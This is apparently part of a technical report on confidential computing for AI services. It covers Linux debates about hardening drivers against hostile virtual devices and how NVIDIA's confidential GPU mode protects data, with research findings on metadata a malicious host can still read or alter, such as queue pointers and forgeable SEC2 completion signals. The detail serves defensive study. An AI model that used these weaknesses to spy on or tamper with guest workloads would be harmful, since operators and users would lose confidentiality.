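Kernel developers generally accept fixes to individual drivers, but they disagree about whether Linux should treat every device as hostile. When Intel's Reshetova asked in January 2023 how to get the new threat model reviewed, Greg Kroah-Hartman called it "a very funny threat model". His objections mattered because he maintains Linux's stable releases and much of its driver code.

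He doubted the premise, saying that SEV and TDX did not really work. David Alan Gilbert of Red Hat agreed that the original SEV was weak but said he had seen no good argument against SEV-SNP or TDX. The later RMPocalypse attack is one such argument against SEV-SNP. Still, a processor flaw that the manufacturer can fix is a poor reason to leave flaws in the drivers.

Kroah-Hartman's objection to the work involved is harder to answer. Linux has a great many PCI drivers, and nobody designed them to withstand a malicious device. Gilbert said he cared only about the few that confidential guests use. Kroah-Hartman answered that everyone wants a different few, which means all of them. He proposed authenticating devices instead. Linux can already refuse to connect a driver to a device until a program in the guest approves the device, and he saw no need to harden drivers if the guest rejected devices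 it couldn't authenticate.

Gilbert replied that a device can present any identifier and that the standards for authenticating PCI devices weren't ready. Authentication also wouldn't necessarily help with a virtual network card, which is a program run by the host. Rödel (2023), in the same discussion, expected most device emulation to stay in the hypervisor for the foreseeable future and therefore considered driver hardening worthwhile. The advocates of hardening have the better argument on this point, because a virtual device provided by an untrusted host, unlike a physical card, has no independent manufacturer that authentication could confirm.

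James Bottomley suggested the less demanding goal of detecting interference rather than defeating every attack, and said most cloud providers were working towards it. Detection would help against many kinds of tampering, but less against a driver exploit, because a host that takes over the guest's kernel may also control the software that would report the attack.

Work on virtio went ahead without agreement on the general question. Tsirkin (2023), who maintains virtio in Linux, said in February 2023 that he had accepted patches adding validation and would continue to do so. He argued that checking everything is a good idea even without a malicious host, because people build virtio devices out of all kinds of software.

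The dispute returned in 2026, when automated bug-finding tools were producing a growing number of security reports. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, proposed a written definition of a security bug. The resulting page in the Linux kernel documentation, *The Linux Kernel threat model*, now treats misbehaviour by a device as an ordinary bug unless the documentation for its driver specifically describes the driver as hardened against hostile input. Reshetova and Bilbao's document, also part of the kernel documentation, counts the same behaviour as an attack on a confidential guest. Developers could therefore classify the same driver report differently depending on which document they apply.

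That confusion was visible in a July 2026 discussion of *virtio-mem*, a virtual device that lets a host change how much memory a guest has. A proposed patch would check the block size that the device reports. Kroah-Hartman complained of conflicting answers about which threats the driver should resist. Tsirkin (2026) answered that the confidential threat model covers anything that could disclose information but excludes denial of service. Developers can use this rule, although they can't always tell at first whether a bad value will only crash the guest or also expose its memory.

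### Defences in 2025 and 2026

On TDX, the processor raises a fault if the guest tries to execute code from shared memory, and the guest can't keep its page tables there either. Tsirkin (2023) recalled that SEV has the same restriction on running code. A host therefore can't simply put a program in a bounce buffer and make the guest run it. But this restriction doesn't stop return-oriented programming, which chains together pieces of code already in the guest's kernel. The *vmxnet3* exploit used this technique and placed only the data that controlled the chain in shared memory.

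Device allow-lists reduce the amount of code the host can attack. An early version of Intel's TDX software for Linux included a filter that ignored PCI and ACPI devices missing from a fixed list. The host can still give a virtual device a false identifier, but it can then reach only a driver that the list permits. The protection therefore depends on those drivers being sound. Hetzelt and colleagues found that the SWIOTLB flaw affected the virtio devices on Intel's list. They also found that Google's confidential VMs used none of the listed devices, so each provider would need its own list.

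In January 2023, Intel was still revising the filter for submission to Linux, and Tsirkin suggested that Linux might offer a standard build configuration for confidential guests. In the July 2026 discussion of *virtio-mem*, developers still described the choice of permitted drivers as the guest's responsibility and acknowledged that most drivers had not been audited. Whoever builds the image for an AI service therefore has to leave out or block unnecessary drivers, which may be all except those for the disk, network card and GPU.

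For the drivers that remain, the main defence is to keep control data in private memory and validate what comes back, as developers did for virtio after the 2020 report. Two proposals from April 2025 would also change the device interface. David Woodhouse suggested putting the bounce buffer on the virtual device, so that the device never needs access to guest memory. Zhu (2025), in *content*, objected that such a buffer would be unencrypted, and proposed encrypting virtio's queue buffers with a key that the driver gives to the device. But if the untrusted host runs the device, the host can get that key. With either design, the driver would still have to check the values it receives.

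Virtio's checks may not be complete. One participant in the July 2026 discussion asked who would make sure an audit had considered every way a device could misbehave, and called checks for selected cases a "band-aid". Fuzzing helps find missing checks, but it can leave much of a driver untested, as VIA's low code coverage shows.

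## How does a confidential GPU protect data sent through shared memory?

The guest and the GPU encrypt the data they exchange, using keys that they agree on at start-up and that the host never sees. A bounce buffer in shared memory that carries model weights therefore holds only ciphertext. The host can copy the ciphertext but can't read it, and if the host changes it, the transfer fails. NVIDIA introduced this GPU confidential mode with the H100. Inside the H100, weights and prompts are plaintext, and access rules prevent the host from accessing them.

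### Why the guest has to trust the GPU

A guest can store encrypted data on a disk or send TLS traffic through a network card without giving either device the key. But a GPU has to multiply the model's weights by numbers derived from the prompt, and its processing units work only on plaintext. It therefore needs access to the same secrets as the guest, so the guest's owner has to trust the GPU's chip and firmware as well as the CPU's.

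The GPU is a physical chip, unlike a virtual disk or network card, so the guest can check a signature that only a genuine GPU could have made. The host assigns the GPU to the guest, and the guest's driver operates it.

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, studied how this works on a server with AMD's SEV-SNP and eight H100s, one of which they assigned to a confidential VM. They assume an attacker who can read and change the traffic on PCIe, the connection between processor and GPU. The attacker can also install different firmware on the GPU, move the GPU from one guest to another or pull it out of the server. They exclude attacks that open the chip's packaging, because these are difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

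### Signed firmware and a clean start

The host turns on the GPU's confidential mode, which takes effect when the GPU next resets. During the reset, the GPU blocks access to its memory until the firmware has erased it (Nertney, 2023, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*). This prevents anyone from recovering the previous customer's data.

The GPU contains several small control processors, and each runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks the firmware of the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU and communicates with the driver. SEC2, which decrypts data and verifies commands, starts last. Some servers have an additional chip that checks the FSP's firmware before the FSP starts.

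The GSP's firmware comes with the guest's driver, which puts it in unprotected memory for the GPU to fetch, and the host could alter it there. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU copies each piece of firmware before checking its signature, so the host can't swap the code between the check and its use. Copying data before checking it is also the remedy for a double fetch in a driver.

### The handshake and its 44 keys

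The driver and the GSP agree on a master secret using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard for authenticating devices and setting up encrypted sessions with them. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each side picks a random number, keeps it private and sends the other a value calculated from it. Each side then combines its own number with the value it received to get the same secret. The host carries both values but can't feasibly calculate the secret from them.

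The two sides then derive all their session keys from the master secret, so they never have to send a key through shared memory. Gu and colleagues counted 44 of these keys on an H100:

| Part of the GPU | What the keys protect | Number of keys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSP | Driver commands and the GSP's replies | 2 |
| GSP | Memory transfers between the driver and the GSP | 2 |
| GSP | Reports of memory faults | 2 |
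| SEC2 | Commands and data from user programs | 2 |
| SEC2 | Commands and data from kernel drivers | 2 |
| SEC2 | Commands to erase GPU memory | 2 |
| Copy engines | Bulk transfers in both directions | 32 |

A copy engine moves data in and out of GPU memory without occupying the units that do calculations. The H100 has eight logical copy engines. Each has one pair of keys for user programs and another for kernel drivers, and each pair has one key for data going to the GPU and one for data coming back, which makes 8 × 2 × 2 = 32 keys. For SEC2, each pair consists of a key for encrypting data and a key for signing commands. The drivers that Gu and colleagues examined didn't yet use the encryption key for erase commands, which is one of the 44 keys.

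Separate keys limit the damage if one leaks. For example, a program that holds only the user keys can't decrypt the kernel drivers' traffic. Using a different key for each direction also prevents the host from sending the guest's own messages back to it as if they came from the GPU.

The keys last only as long as the session. If the driver shuts down, the guest loses them, and the GPU will not start a new session until it has been reset and erased. NVIDIA therefore tells operators to run a small background program that keeps the driver loaded.

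### How the guest checks the GPU

A Diffie-Hellman exchange doesn't prove who is at the other end. The guest also has to attest the GPU before sending it anything secret.

NVIDIA burns a unique private key into each H100 during manufacturing and says that it destroys every other copy. At each full reset, the GPU derives an attestation key from its built-in secret and measurements of its firmware, so different firmware would produce a different key. The GPU signs its reports with this attestation key.

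The guest sends the GPU a random number of at least 128 bits, which the GPU includes in the signed report so that the host can't substitute an old one. The guest's verifier then checks a chain of five certificates, from the one for the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate, and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them. The driver supplies part of this chain. Gu and colleagues note that the verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate in case the driver has been compromised. The report contains 64 records of the GPU's firmware and configuration, which the verifier compares with reference values that NVIDIA has signed.

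In full confidential mode, the driver refuses to run any work until the verifier or the user marks the GPU as ready. Developer mode uses the same encryption but leaves the GPU's performance counters open for debugging. In this mode the GPU is already marked as ready, which NVIDIA (2025) lists as a known issue in its release notes. A service can detect developer mode through attestation, which fails in that mode. Because the host chooses the mode, a service that skips attestation could run on a GPU whose counters reveal what it is doing.

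A careful owner releases the key to the weights only after both the guest and the GPU have passed attestation. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a remote service that checks the evidence from both together.

### From private memory to the GPU and back

Suppose that an inference program has read a block of weights from disk and decrypted it in private memory. The block reaches the GPU as follows:

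1. The program asks CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, to copy the block to the GPU.
2. CUDA encrypts the block in private memory with one of the copy engines' keys. It also calculates an authentication tag, a short code that depends on the key and on every bit of the ciphertext.
3. CUDA puts the ciphertext and the tag in a bounce buffer in shared memory.
4. The copy engine fetches them across PCIe by DMA.
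5. The copy engine decrypts the block and checks the tag. If the tag is right, the plaintext goes into protected GPU memory. If it is wrong, the transfer fails.
6. The GPU's processing units read the weights from protected memory whenever they need them, with no further decryption.

Protected GPU memory takes up most of the GPU's memory. NVIDIA leaves a small part unprotected for exchanging encrypted data.

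After the GPU calculates the next token of an answer, a copy engine encrypts the token's number with the key for data leaving the GPU and writes it to a bounce buffer. CUDA copies it into private memory, checks its authentication tag and decrypts it. The inference program turns the number into text, and the guest encrypts the text with TLS before passing it to the network card. Each token therefore goes through shared memory at least twice, encrypted under unrelated keys.

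The GPU's confidential mode turns on encryption automatically, whereas the guest's owner has to remember to turn on disk encryption. Existing programs mostly run unchanged, though more slowly when they move a lot of data. CUDA also encrypts the pages it moves automatically between main memory and GPU memory. The encryption should also cover any part of the KV cache that a service moves out of the GPU.

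The mode disables some features that would bypass the encrypted route. For example, a program can't give the GPU direct access to ordinary guest memory. NVIDIA also lists GPUDirect RDMA as incompatible. This feature lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly, which helps when spreading a large model across several servers.

The hardware also guards against a flawed GPU program leaking data by copying plaintext from protected to shared memory. Once a processing unit has accessed protected memory, any attempt to access anything outside it causes a memory fault. A copy engine can move data out of protected memory, but it encrypts the data on the way.

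### How AES-GCM detects changes and replays

The guest and the GPU encrypt their traffic with AES-GCM, using 256-bit keys. Each message also needs an initialization vector (IV), a 96-bit number that doesn't have to be secret. AES-GCM uses the key *K* and the IV *N* to generate a stream of random-looking blocks, and it XORs each block of plaintext *P* with one of them:

*Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ E(K, N, i)*

Here *i* is the block's position in the message. The receiver generates the same stream and XORs it with the ciphertext to recover the plaintext.

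Encryption of this kind doesn't prevent tampering. Flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext, so the host could change a weight without being able to read it. To detect such changes, the receiver calculates its own tag from the ciphertext it received and compares it with the one the sender attached. The host can't calculate a matching tag for altered data because it doesn't have the key.

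The host could still record a genuine message and deliver it again later with its original tag. To detect this, the guest and the GPU increase the IV after every message, and the receiver uses its own count, ignoring any IV that arrives with the data (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). If the host delivers message 500 in place of message 730, the GPU checks it with the IV for message 730, and the tag doesn't match. The check also fails if the host leaves out a message or swaps two.

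This method is harder to use for disk encryption. With GPU traffic, both sides keep count of the messages they exchange during a session. With a disk, the guest must be able to read blocks in any order, including blocks it wrote before its last restart, so it can't tell from a running count which version of a block is current.

The counting has to be reliable, because AES-GCM fails badly if two messages use the same key and IV. Both messages then use the same stream, which cancels out when the host XORs their ciphertexts:

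*C ⊕ C′ = P ⊕ P′*

If one message was a block of weights from a public model, the host would know *P* and could calculate *P′*, which might be a prompt. Gu and colleagues found that each channel, a queue through which software sends work to a copy engine, keeps a separate count for each direction. But all the user channels on an engine share the same two keys. If two channels started counting from the same number, they would reuse IVs, so part of the IV presumably identifies the channel.

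NVIDIA's release notes warn that transfers fail once an engine has used all its IVs. A full 96-bit counter would last more than two trillion years at a billion messages a second, so the warning also implies that a much smaller part of the IV counts messages.

The guest and GPU can start again with fresh IVs by replacing the keys. NVIDIA's software does this automatically for a single H100, which is a Hopper GPU, but the August 2025 release couldn't do it for guests with several Hopper GPUs or on Blackwell, the next generation. With several Hopper GPUs, the owner had to restart the confidential VM to get new keys. NVIDIA also warns that an attacker who collects a very large amount of ciphertext under one key has a better chance of breaking the encryption, and it leaves customers to decide how much use of one key to accept.

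### The register firewall

On an ordinary server, the host can read the GPU's memory directly, so encrypting the data sent to the GPU would achieve little. A PCIe device gives the processor access to its memory and control registers through windows in the processor's address space. These windows are called BARs, after the base address registers that set their location. A host administrator can use them to read customer data or change how the GPU operates.

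In confidential mode, a firewall on the GPU closes the windows onto protected memory and blocks most of the registers. Gu and colleagues measured the effect by scanning the H100's 16-megabyte register window in about 4.2 million 4-byte reads. With the mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value and 80.25% returned an error code. With the mode on, 99.78% returned zero, 0.19% returned an error code and 0.02% returned a non-zero value.

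That 0.02% amounts to 1,042 register fields that the host can still read. The host needs some registers to manage the GPU. A field that shows only the model number would be harmless, but one that changes with the GPU's workload could help the host infer what the service is doing. NVIDIA hasn't published what the registers do, and Gu and colleagues called on the company to explain why these fields remain readable.

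The scan doesn't show what the other registers do either. A zero may mean that the firewall is hiding the register, that no register exists at that address, or that the register's value was zero. The scan only read the registers, so it doesn't show which ones the host can write to.

NVIDIA closes several other routes into the GPU. Servers usually have a management controller, a small separate computer that lets technicians reach the hardware even when the main system is off. In confidential mode, the H100 gives this controller only general information about the card's health. The GPU also disables its hardware debugging port and, outside developer mode, its performance counters, which an attacker could use to infer what a program is doing.

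### Plaintext in GPU memory

The H100 doesn't encrypt its memory, which sits in the same package as the processor. The reason Nertney gives is that common physical attack tools can't reach connections inside the package. Without encryption, the GPU can read its memory at full speed.

The drawback is that nothing else protects the data if the access rules fail. If a flaw in an H100's firewall or firmware let the host read protected memory, the host would see weights, prompts and the KV cache unencrypted, whereas a host that reads a private page on SEV-SNP gets only ciphertext.

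It is less clear whether Blackwell encrypts its memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur, whose paper covers both generations, mention keys that "encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories". But the H100 paper has almost the same sentence and also states that the H100's memory isn't encrypted, so the phrase doesn't show that Blackwell's memory is.

NVIDIA's release notes show that memory encryption depends on the GPU model. They state that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card, encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory chips. The otherwise very similar entry for the B200, Blackwell's main data-centre GPU, doesn't mention such encryption. NVIDIA's later description of confidential computing on Blackwell mentions encrypted links between B200 and B300 GPUs but makes no claim about their memory. The difference makes sense because an attacker can probe external chips far more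 easily than memory inside the GPU's package. An AI service should assume that a B200 or B300 holds its data in memory as plaintext unless NVIDIA says otherwise.

### Links between GPUs

A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, but each H100 in Gu and colleagues' server has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so the service has to divide the model among several GPUs. While producing an answer, the GPUs exchange intermediate results derived from the prompt. In NVIDIA's large servers, these results travel over direct connections called NVLink and through switches called NVSwitches.

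Hopper GPUs don't encrypt the data they send to one another over the links between them. In a mode called Protected PCIe, the host assigns eight GPUs and four switches to a single guest. The guest and the GPUs do encrypt the data they exchange over PCIe.

NVIDIA had planned to encrypt transfers between GPUs. In 2023, Nertney described encrypted transfers that used bounce buffers in the unprotected part of GPU memory, and listed snooping on NVLink among the attacks that the H100's encryption would stop. NVIDIA dropped this encryption from Protected PCIe to improve speed. The corresponding passage of the 2025 paper mentions only PCIe.

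An attacker can't exploit the missing encryption on the links just by controlling the hypervisor, because their traffic doesn't pass through the host's memory. Gu and colleagues say that someone who could intercept traffic on the links or at the switches might read or alter it, but they didn't test this because their server supported only one GPU per confidential VM. The missing encryption therefore matters little to an owner worried about a hacker in the cloud provider's software, but it gives an owner worried about the provider's technicians more reason to avoid Protected PCIe.

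Blackwell fixes this with encryption hardware in NVLink. The August 2025 release still limited Blackwell to one GPU per guest. A user later reported in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that eight B200s were working with encrypted links on driver version 590. NVIDIA now lists this as supported on the B200 and B300.

| GPU | Traffic with the guest | Links between GPUs | GPU memory |
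| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | Encrypted | Plaintext | Plaintext |
| B200 | Encrypted | Encrypted | No claim of encryption |
| RTX PRO 6000 | Encrypted | One GPU per guest in the August 2025 release | Encrypted |

### What NVIDIA has published and what researchers inferred

NVIDIA's white papers describe the main points of the design: the bounce buffers, AES-GCM, message counting, attestation and the H100's unencrypted memory. NVIDIA also publishes the source code of its Linux kernel drivers. Gu and colleagues added logging to these drivers, which let them follow the start-up sequence and list the keys.

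The GPU's firmware is closed, so it is harder to establish what happens inside the chip. According to an NVIDIA talk, the FSP turns on confidential mode and handles attestation, but according to NVIDIA's patents, SEC2 does both. Gu and colleagues think the work may have moved from one processor to the other as the design developed. They argue that the difference doesn't affect security, because the guest has to trust both processors. The source for the processors' startup order is a forum post by an NVIDIA engineer.

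CUDA is also closed-source, which matters more to an AI service because CUDA handles its weights, prompts and answers. Gu and colleagues replaced CUDA's encryption library with a version that recorded every call. They saw CUDA obtain the keys for the copy engines and for SEC2, which fits the route described above. They call the rest of their account "reasoned speculation", including how CUDA protects the smaller pieces of data that specify which program the GPU runs and with what inputs. Their table of findings lists both the confidentiality and the integrity of the CUDA route as unknown. They could determine more about the kernel drivers' own traffic, and found that some of the queue data around the encrypted messages was unprotected.

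## What remains exposed around the encrypted GPU traffic?

The host can still see much of the information that the guest and the GPU use to coordinate their work, and can change some of it. On an H100, the visible information includes the positions of messages in some queues, certain commands, and signals that work has finished. The researchers who found these gaps didn't recover any weights, prompts or answers, but they could examine only part of CUDA, the software that carries all three.

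### Six paths between guest and GPU

Gu and colleagues identified six kinds of traffic that cross shared memory between a confidential VM and its GPU. They read the source code of NVIDIA's kernel drivers, added logging and watched the drivers run. For some tests they also read the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a malicious host would. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) first described these experiments, and the 2026 paper rates each path.

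The tests used two guests under SEV-SNP, each with 64 GB of memory and one H100. One ran NVIDIA driver 550.54.15 with CUDA 12.4, and the other ran driver 570.86.15 with CUDA 12.8.

Each path has one rating for confidentiality and one for integrity. "Confirmed" means the researchers confirmed a leak or an integrity violation, and "low risk" means a potential vulnerability that they consider minor. The table lists the worse rating first.

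| Path | What it carries | Ratings by Gu and colleagues | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control calls | Driver commands to the GSP, and its replies | Confirmed, low risk | Plaintext queue metadata that the host can change |
| GSP memory transfers | Small blocks of data between the driver and the GSP | Low risk, no issue seen | Large transfers take longer |
| Fault reports | Notices of failed memory accesses on the GPU | Low risk, no issue seen | Host can see when a new fault arrives |
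| Unified memory | Commands that move pages and update page tables | Confirmed, low risk | Unprotected queue data and completion signals |
| Memory scrubbing | Commands to erase freed GPU memory | Confirmed, low risk | Readable commands, unprotected completion signals |
| CUDA | Weights, prompts, answers and GPU programs | Unknown, unknown | Closed-source software |

A "confirmed" rating applies to the data around a message. In all three cases, the most sensitive contents were encrypted or the commands contained no user secrets.

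### Control calls: encrypted contents, readable envelopes

The GSP, the processor that manages the GPU, does some of the driver's work. The driver sends it commands, and the GSP returns results and event notifications. To interpret the calls in their log, Gu and colleagues extracted the codes of 1,588 commands from NVIDIA's software development kit.

The calls pass through a region of shared memory that contains a command queue, a status queue for the replies and an address table. The table gives the GPU the location of every page in the region. It has 129 entries: one for the table itself, one for each queue's header, and one for each of each queue's 63 slots.

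A command reaches the GSP in four steps:

1. The driver prepares a header with the call's sequence number and the number of slots it occupies.
2. The driver encrypts the contents of the call in private memory, then adds an authentication tag and a checksum to the header.
3. The driver copies the header and the ciphertext into the command queue.
4. The GSP fetches them, verifies the checksum and the tag, decrypts the contents and carries out the command.

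The encryption covers only the contents, leaving the address table, the queue headers and the header of each call in plaintext. Gu and colleagues confirmed this by reading them from the hypervisor. A host can recognise the address table because its first entry is the table's own address, and can then use the table to find every slot.

Each queue header contains a write pointer, which marks where the sender will put its next message, and a read pointer, which marks where the receiver will look next. By watching both, a host can tell when the driver makes a call, how many calls are waiting and how quickly the GSP handles them. The sequence number shows roughly how many calls came before. It had reached 2,186 in a memory dump shown in the conference slides by Gu and colleagues.

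The number of slots may reveal more. Gu and colleagues say that if a call takes up more than one slot, the host can infer its type "with high accuracy", presumably because few types of call are that long. They don't give a figure for the accuracy.

The host can probably learn more from this about when a service starts and shuts down than about its answers. CUDA contacts the kernel driver mainly when it initialises, sets up channels, gets its keys or cleans up memory. A service that has already loaded its model may therefore generate many tokens without making a control call for each one. Gu and colleagues didn't test whether the pattern of calls can identify a model or a workload.

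### Could the host reorder or repeat a control call?

The host can read and write the queue headers. Moving a pointer back might make the receiver process an old call again. Moving it forward might make the receiver skip a call, and moving it back and forth might change the order of calls. Gu and colleagues conclude that this "may partially undermine execution integrity" and rate the risk as low. They don't report carrying out such an attack.

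The host can't forge or alter a call to the GSP because it lacks the key needed to calculate a valid tag. The tag alone doesn't stop the host from replaying a genuine call, since that call's tag is already valid. The copy engines' channels protect against replay by counting messages. If the GSP also counts calls, it would reject any that are repeated or out of order.

Some evidence in the slides suggests that the tag covers the order of the calls. AES-GCM can authenticate extra data that stays readable, and each call's header has a field for such data. In the dump that Gu and colleagues show, this field holds the same number as the sequence field. If the tag covers that number, the host can't relabel an old call as a new one. The GSP would still have to reject numbers that arrive out of order, which is hard to check because its firmware is closed.

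If the GSP rejects commands that are repeated or out of order, changing the pointers could stop the GPU from working, which is outside the threat model, but couldn't make it act on an old command. If the GSP doesn't reject them, the damage would depend on the command. Repeating a status request might do nothing, while skipping a command that changes a setting could leave the GPU in a state that doesn't match the driver's record of it.

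The status queue raises the same concern as virtio's queues, because the guest's driver reads pointers and slot counts that the host may have altered. The driver copies each reply into private memory before verifying and decrypting it, which prevents a double fetch, but it also has to check that each pointer and count is within range before using it. Gu and colleagues studied what the queues expose but don't report fuzzing the driver with malformed values.

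### The timing of GSP memory transfers

The driver sometimes needs to read or write a small amount of protected GPU memory. On an ordinary server it could do this directly through one of the GPU's memory windows, but confidential mode closes that window, so the driver makes a control call that specifies the size, source and destination. For a read, the GSP encrypts the data and copies it to a bounce buffer, where the driver collects it. For a write, the driver encrypts the data and the GSP fetches it.

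Gu and colleagues logged every such transfer from the start of a confidential VM to its shutdown. The 4,394 transfers (453 reads and 3,941 writes) ranged from 8 to 4,096 bytes, and their times fell into two groups. Size made little difference for transfers of 8 to 256 bytes, because the control call took up most of the time. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took visibly longer.

A host that could time the transfers might therefore distinguish a large one from a small one. But Gu and colleagues took their measurements by intercepting the transfers in the driver, whereas a host would have to estimate the times from changes in the queues. The host may be able to learn the size more easily by checking how much of the bounce buffer has changed, because AES-GCM ciphertext is as long as the plaintext.

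These transfers also carry little data. Even if all 4,394 had been the maximum size, they would have moved only about 18 megabytes, so the weights of a large model must travel by another path. The GSP timing result is a real measurement, but on its own it shows little about the secrets of an AI service.

### Fault reports

A memory fault occurs when a GPU program tries to use an address it can't access, such as one beyond the end of its memory. The GPU normally records the fault in a buffer that the CPU can also read. In confidential mode this buffer is in protected GPU memory, so the GSP encrypts each fault report and copies it to shared memory. The GSP then notifies the driver, which checks the report's authentication tag and decrypts the report.

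To study this path, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that deliberately caused faults. The reports were well protected, and the only leak was a pointer that the GSP advances whenever it adds a report. NVIDIA exposes this pointer through a GPU register that the host can read, so the host can tell when a fault has occurred but not which address or program caused it.

Gu and colleagues consider the risk low because faults are rare. That seems right for a service that keeps its model and KV cache in GPU memory. A service that uses unified memory to handle more data than the GPU can hold may cause faults far more often, because the driver can also learn from a fault that the GPU needs a page from main memory. The pointer could then reveal something about the service's activity. The experiment used deliberate errors and didn't measure this case.

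### Unified memory and its signed commands

Unified memory lets a program use one set of addresses for both main memory and GPU memory, while a driver moves pages between them as needed. The driver gives this work to the copy engines. On an ordinary server, it uses four structures that both the processor and the GPU can access:

- a command buffer, which contains the commands
- a work list, whose entries point to command buffers
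- a put pointer, which shows how far the driver has filled the work list
- a completion signal, a number that the GPU increases when it has finished (NVIDIA calls it a semaphore)

In a confidential VM, leaving these structures in shared memory would let the host read and alter them. Moving them all into protected GPU memory creates a different difficulty, because the guest can't write there directly. NVIDIA's solution starts with SEC2, the GPU processor that verifies commands:

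1. When the driver starts, it writes a set of fixed setup commands to shared memory and signs them with a key that it shares with SEC2.
2. SEC2 checks the signatures and sets up 16 launch channels, each paired with a channel that tracks its progress. The work lists and put pointers of all these channels are in protected GPU memory.
3. For each later job, the driver encrypts the commands, along with instructions for launching them, and puts the ciphertext in shared memory.
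4. The launch channel decrypts the instructions and the commands into protected memory and starts the job on another copy engine.
5. The GPU encrypts the completion signals before writing them to shared memory, where the driver collects them.

Gu and colleagues found a gap in the SEC2 channel, which sets up the other channels. Its commands are signed but not encrypted, and its work list, put pointer and completion signals are neither signed nor encrypted. They found no gap in steps 3 to 5, which handle the sensitive part of the work.

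Reading the setup commands reveals little to the host, since they are the same predefined commands each time and contain no secrets. The host could try changing the work list to point to its own commands, but the signature should prevent SEC2 from running them because the host doesn't have the key needed to sign new or altered commands.

A signature shows who wrote a command but not necessarily when, so a host might point SEC2 back to an old command buffer whose signature is still valid. SEC2 could detect this if the signature also covered a counter, but Gu and colleagues don't describe one. Since these commands only set up channels, replaying them seems more likely to disrupt the GPU than to expose data. The researchers describe the effect on integrity as partial.

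### Memory scrubbing

Scrubbing means overwriting GPU memory with zeros after a program finishes with it. On an ordinary server, a copy engine does this. In confidential mode, the driver sends the job to SEC2, which accepts signed commands. The driver divides a large area into chunks and signs the commands for each one. For each chunk, SEC2 verifies the signature, erases the memory and updates a completion signal. It sends a final signal once it has erased the whole area.

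The host can read the commands in shared memory, so it can see when the guest releases GPU memory. It can probably also see how much, because a command to erase memory has to specify an area. The signature stops the host from shrinking or moving that area.

The completion signals have no such protection. SEC2 can decrypt and verify data but can't encrypt it, and Gu and colleagues found no key for data going from SEC2 to the driver. A host could therefore forge a signal and cause the driver to treat a chunk of memory as erased when SEC2 hadn't erased it. The driver might then give that memory to another program with the old data still in it.

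The host couldn't read the old data, because the memory would still be inside the protected region. The next customer shouldn't receive it either, since the GPU erases its memory during a reset. People who share a guest would be most at risk, for example if one confidential VM runs separate programs for several customers. This follows from the design, but Gu and colleagues don't report an attack that recovered unerased data.

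### What the researchers could see of CUDA

CUDA handles the data that AI service operators most want to protect, but Gu and colleagues could establish the least about this path because its code is closed.

They wrote a small test program that reserved GPU memory, copied data to the GPU and ran calculations there. Their logs recorded the keys that CUDA obtained and its calls to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. But CUDA copied the data and launched the calculations within its own code, which the researchers couldn't follow.

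Gu and colleagues filled in the rest by asking what would need protection. They divide the data into five categories:

| Data | Protection that Gu and colleagues infer |
| --- | --- |
| User data, such as weights | Encryption with a copy engine's key |
| Code of the GPU programs | Encryption with a copy engine's key |
| Arguments, such as dimensions and the addresses of data | Encryption by CUDA, then decryption by a GPU security processor such as SEC2 |
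| Launch settings, such as the number of threads and the memory required | The same as for arguments |
| Command buffers, work lists and completion signals | Storage in protected GPU memory, or encryption while in shared memory |

The inference is strongest for user data, because CUDA fetches the right keys and NVIDIA's white papers describe the same route. Prompts are also user data, although the researchers' examples are datasets and weights.

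There is less evidence that the arguments and launch settings are encrypted. On an ordinary server the processor writes them to the GPU in plaintext, and Gu and colleagues reason that confidential mode can't allow this. They are probably right, but they inferred this rather than observed it. If the arguments and settings were exposed, they could reveal information about the prompt even if the prompt itself stayed encrypted, because the dimensions of a calculation can depend on the prompt's length.

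The last row is the most uncertain. In the open-source drivers, which the researchers could inspect, SEC2's queue data and completion signals were exposed. CUDA also has keys for SEC2. If CUDA receives completion signals directly from SEC2, they would be unencrypted for the same reason as those for scrubbing. CUDA may avoid the problem by launching its work through a copy engine, as the unified-memory driver does. The experiments don't show which method CUDA uses.

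Gu and colleagues say that the remaining leaks "can enable inference of computational behavior". They showed that the host can read the metadata needed for this in the control queues, but they didn't run a language model and try to infer its architecture, prompt or answer from that metadata. None of their tests broke the encryption or read protected GPU memory from the host.

### Proposed fixes and later drivers

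Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the queue metadata for control calls and the exposed fields of the SEC2 channel. For GSP transfers, they suggest making every control call take the same time or adding random variation to the timing. They attribute the gaps largely to old code, because NVIDIA built confidential mode on top of several existing ways of moving data, each with its own format, and has to update them one by one.

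Authenticated encryption would stop the host from reading the pointers or substituting its own values. The host could still detect some activity, because the ciphertext would change whenever a pointer moved. SEC2's completion signals are harder to protect. The researchers don't know why SEC2 can't encrypt, and say NVIDIA needs to clarify this. If the limit is in the hardware, NVIDIA would have to send the signals through another part of the GPU, such as a copy engine, which already encrypts them for unified memory.

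Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, but their paper doesn't include a reply. They note one improvement in later drivers, which have separate keys for scrubbing commands. Earlier versions signed those commands with the same key as SEC2's other kernel commands. The researchers speculate that NVIDIA may eventually encrypt the scrubbing commands with the key that is still unused. They don't say whether the switch to separate keys was related to their report.

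Newer hardware doesn't necessarily close these gaps. According to the driver 590 release notes cited by Gu and colleagues, both Hopper and Blackwell GPUs still exchange encrypted data with the guest through bounce buffers. NVIDIA's NVLink encryption on the B200 and B300 protects traffic between GPUs, so it wouldn't hide a queue between the GPU and the guest. The cited release notes don't list which queue fields the newer driver encrypts. Operators of AI services that use this driver should assume that the host can still watch these queues unless NVIDIA documents a change or repeated tests show one.

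## What can the host infer from the size and timing of encrypted transfers?

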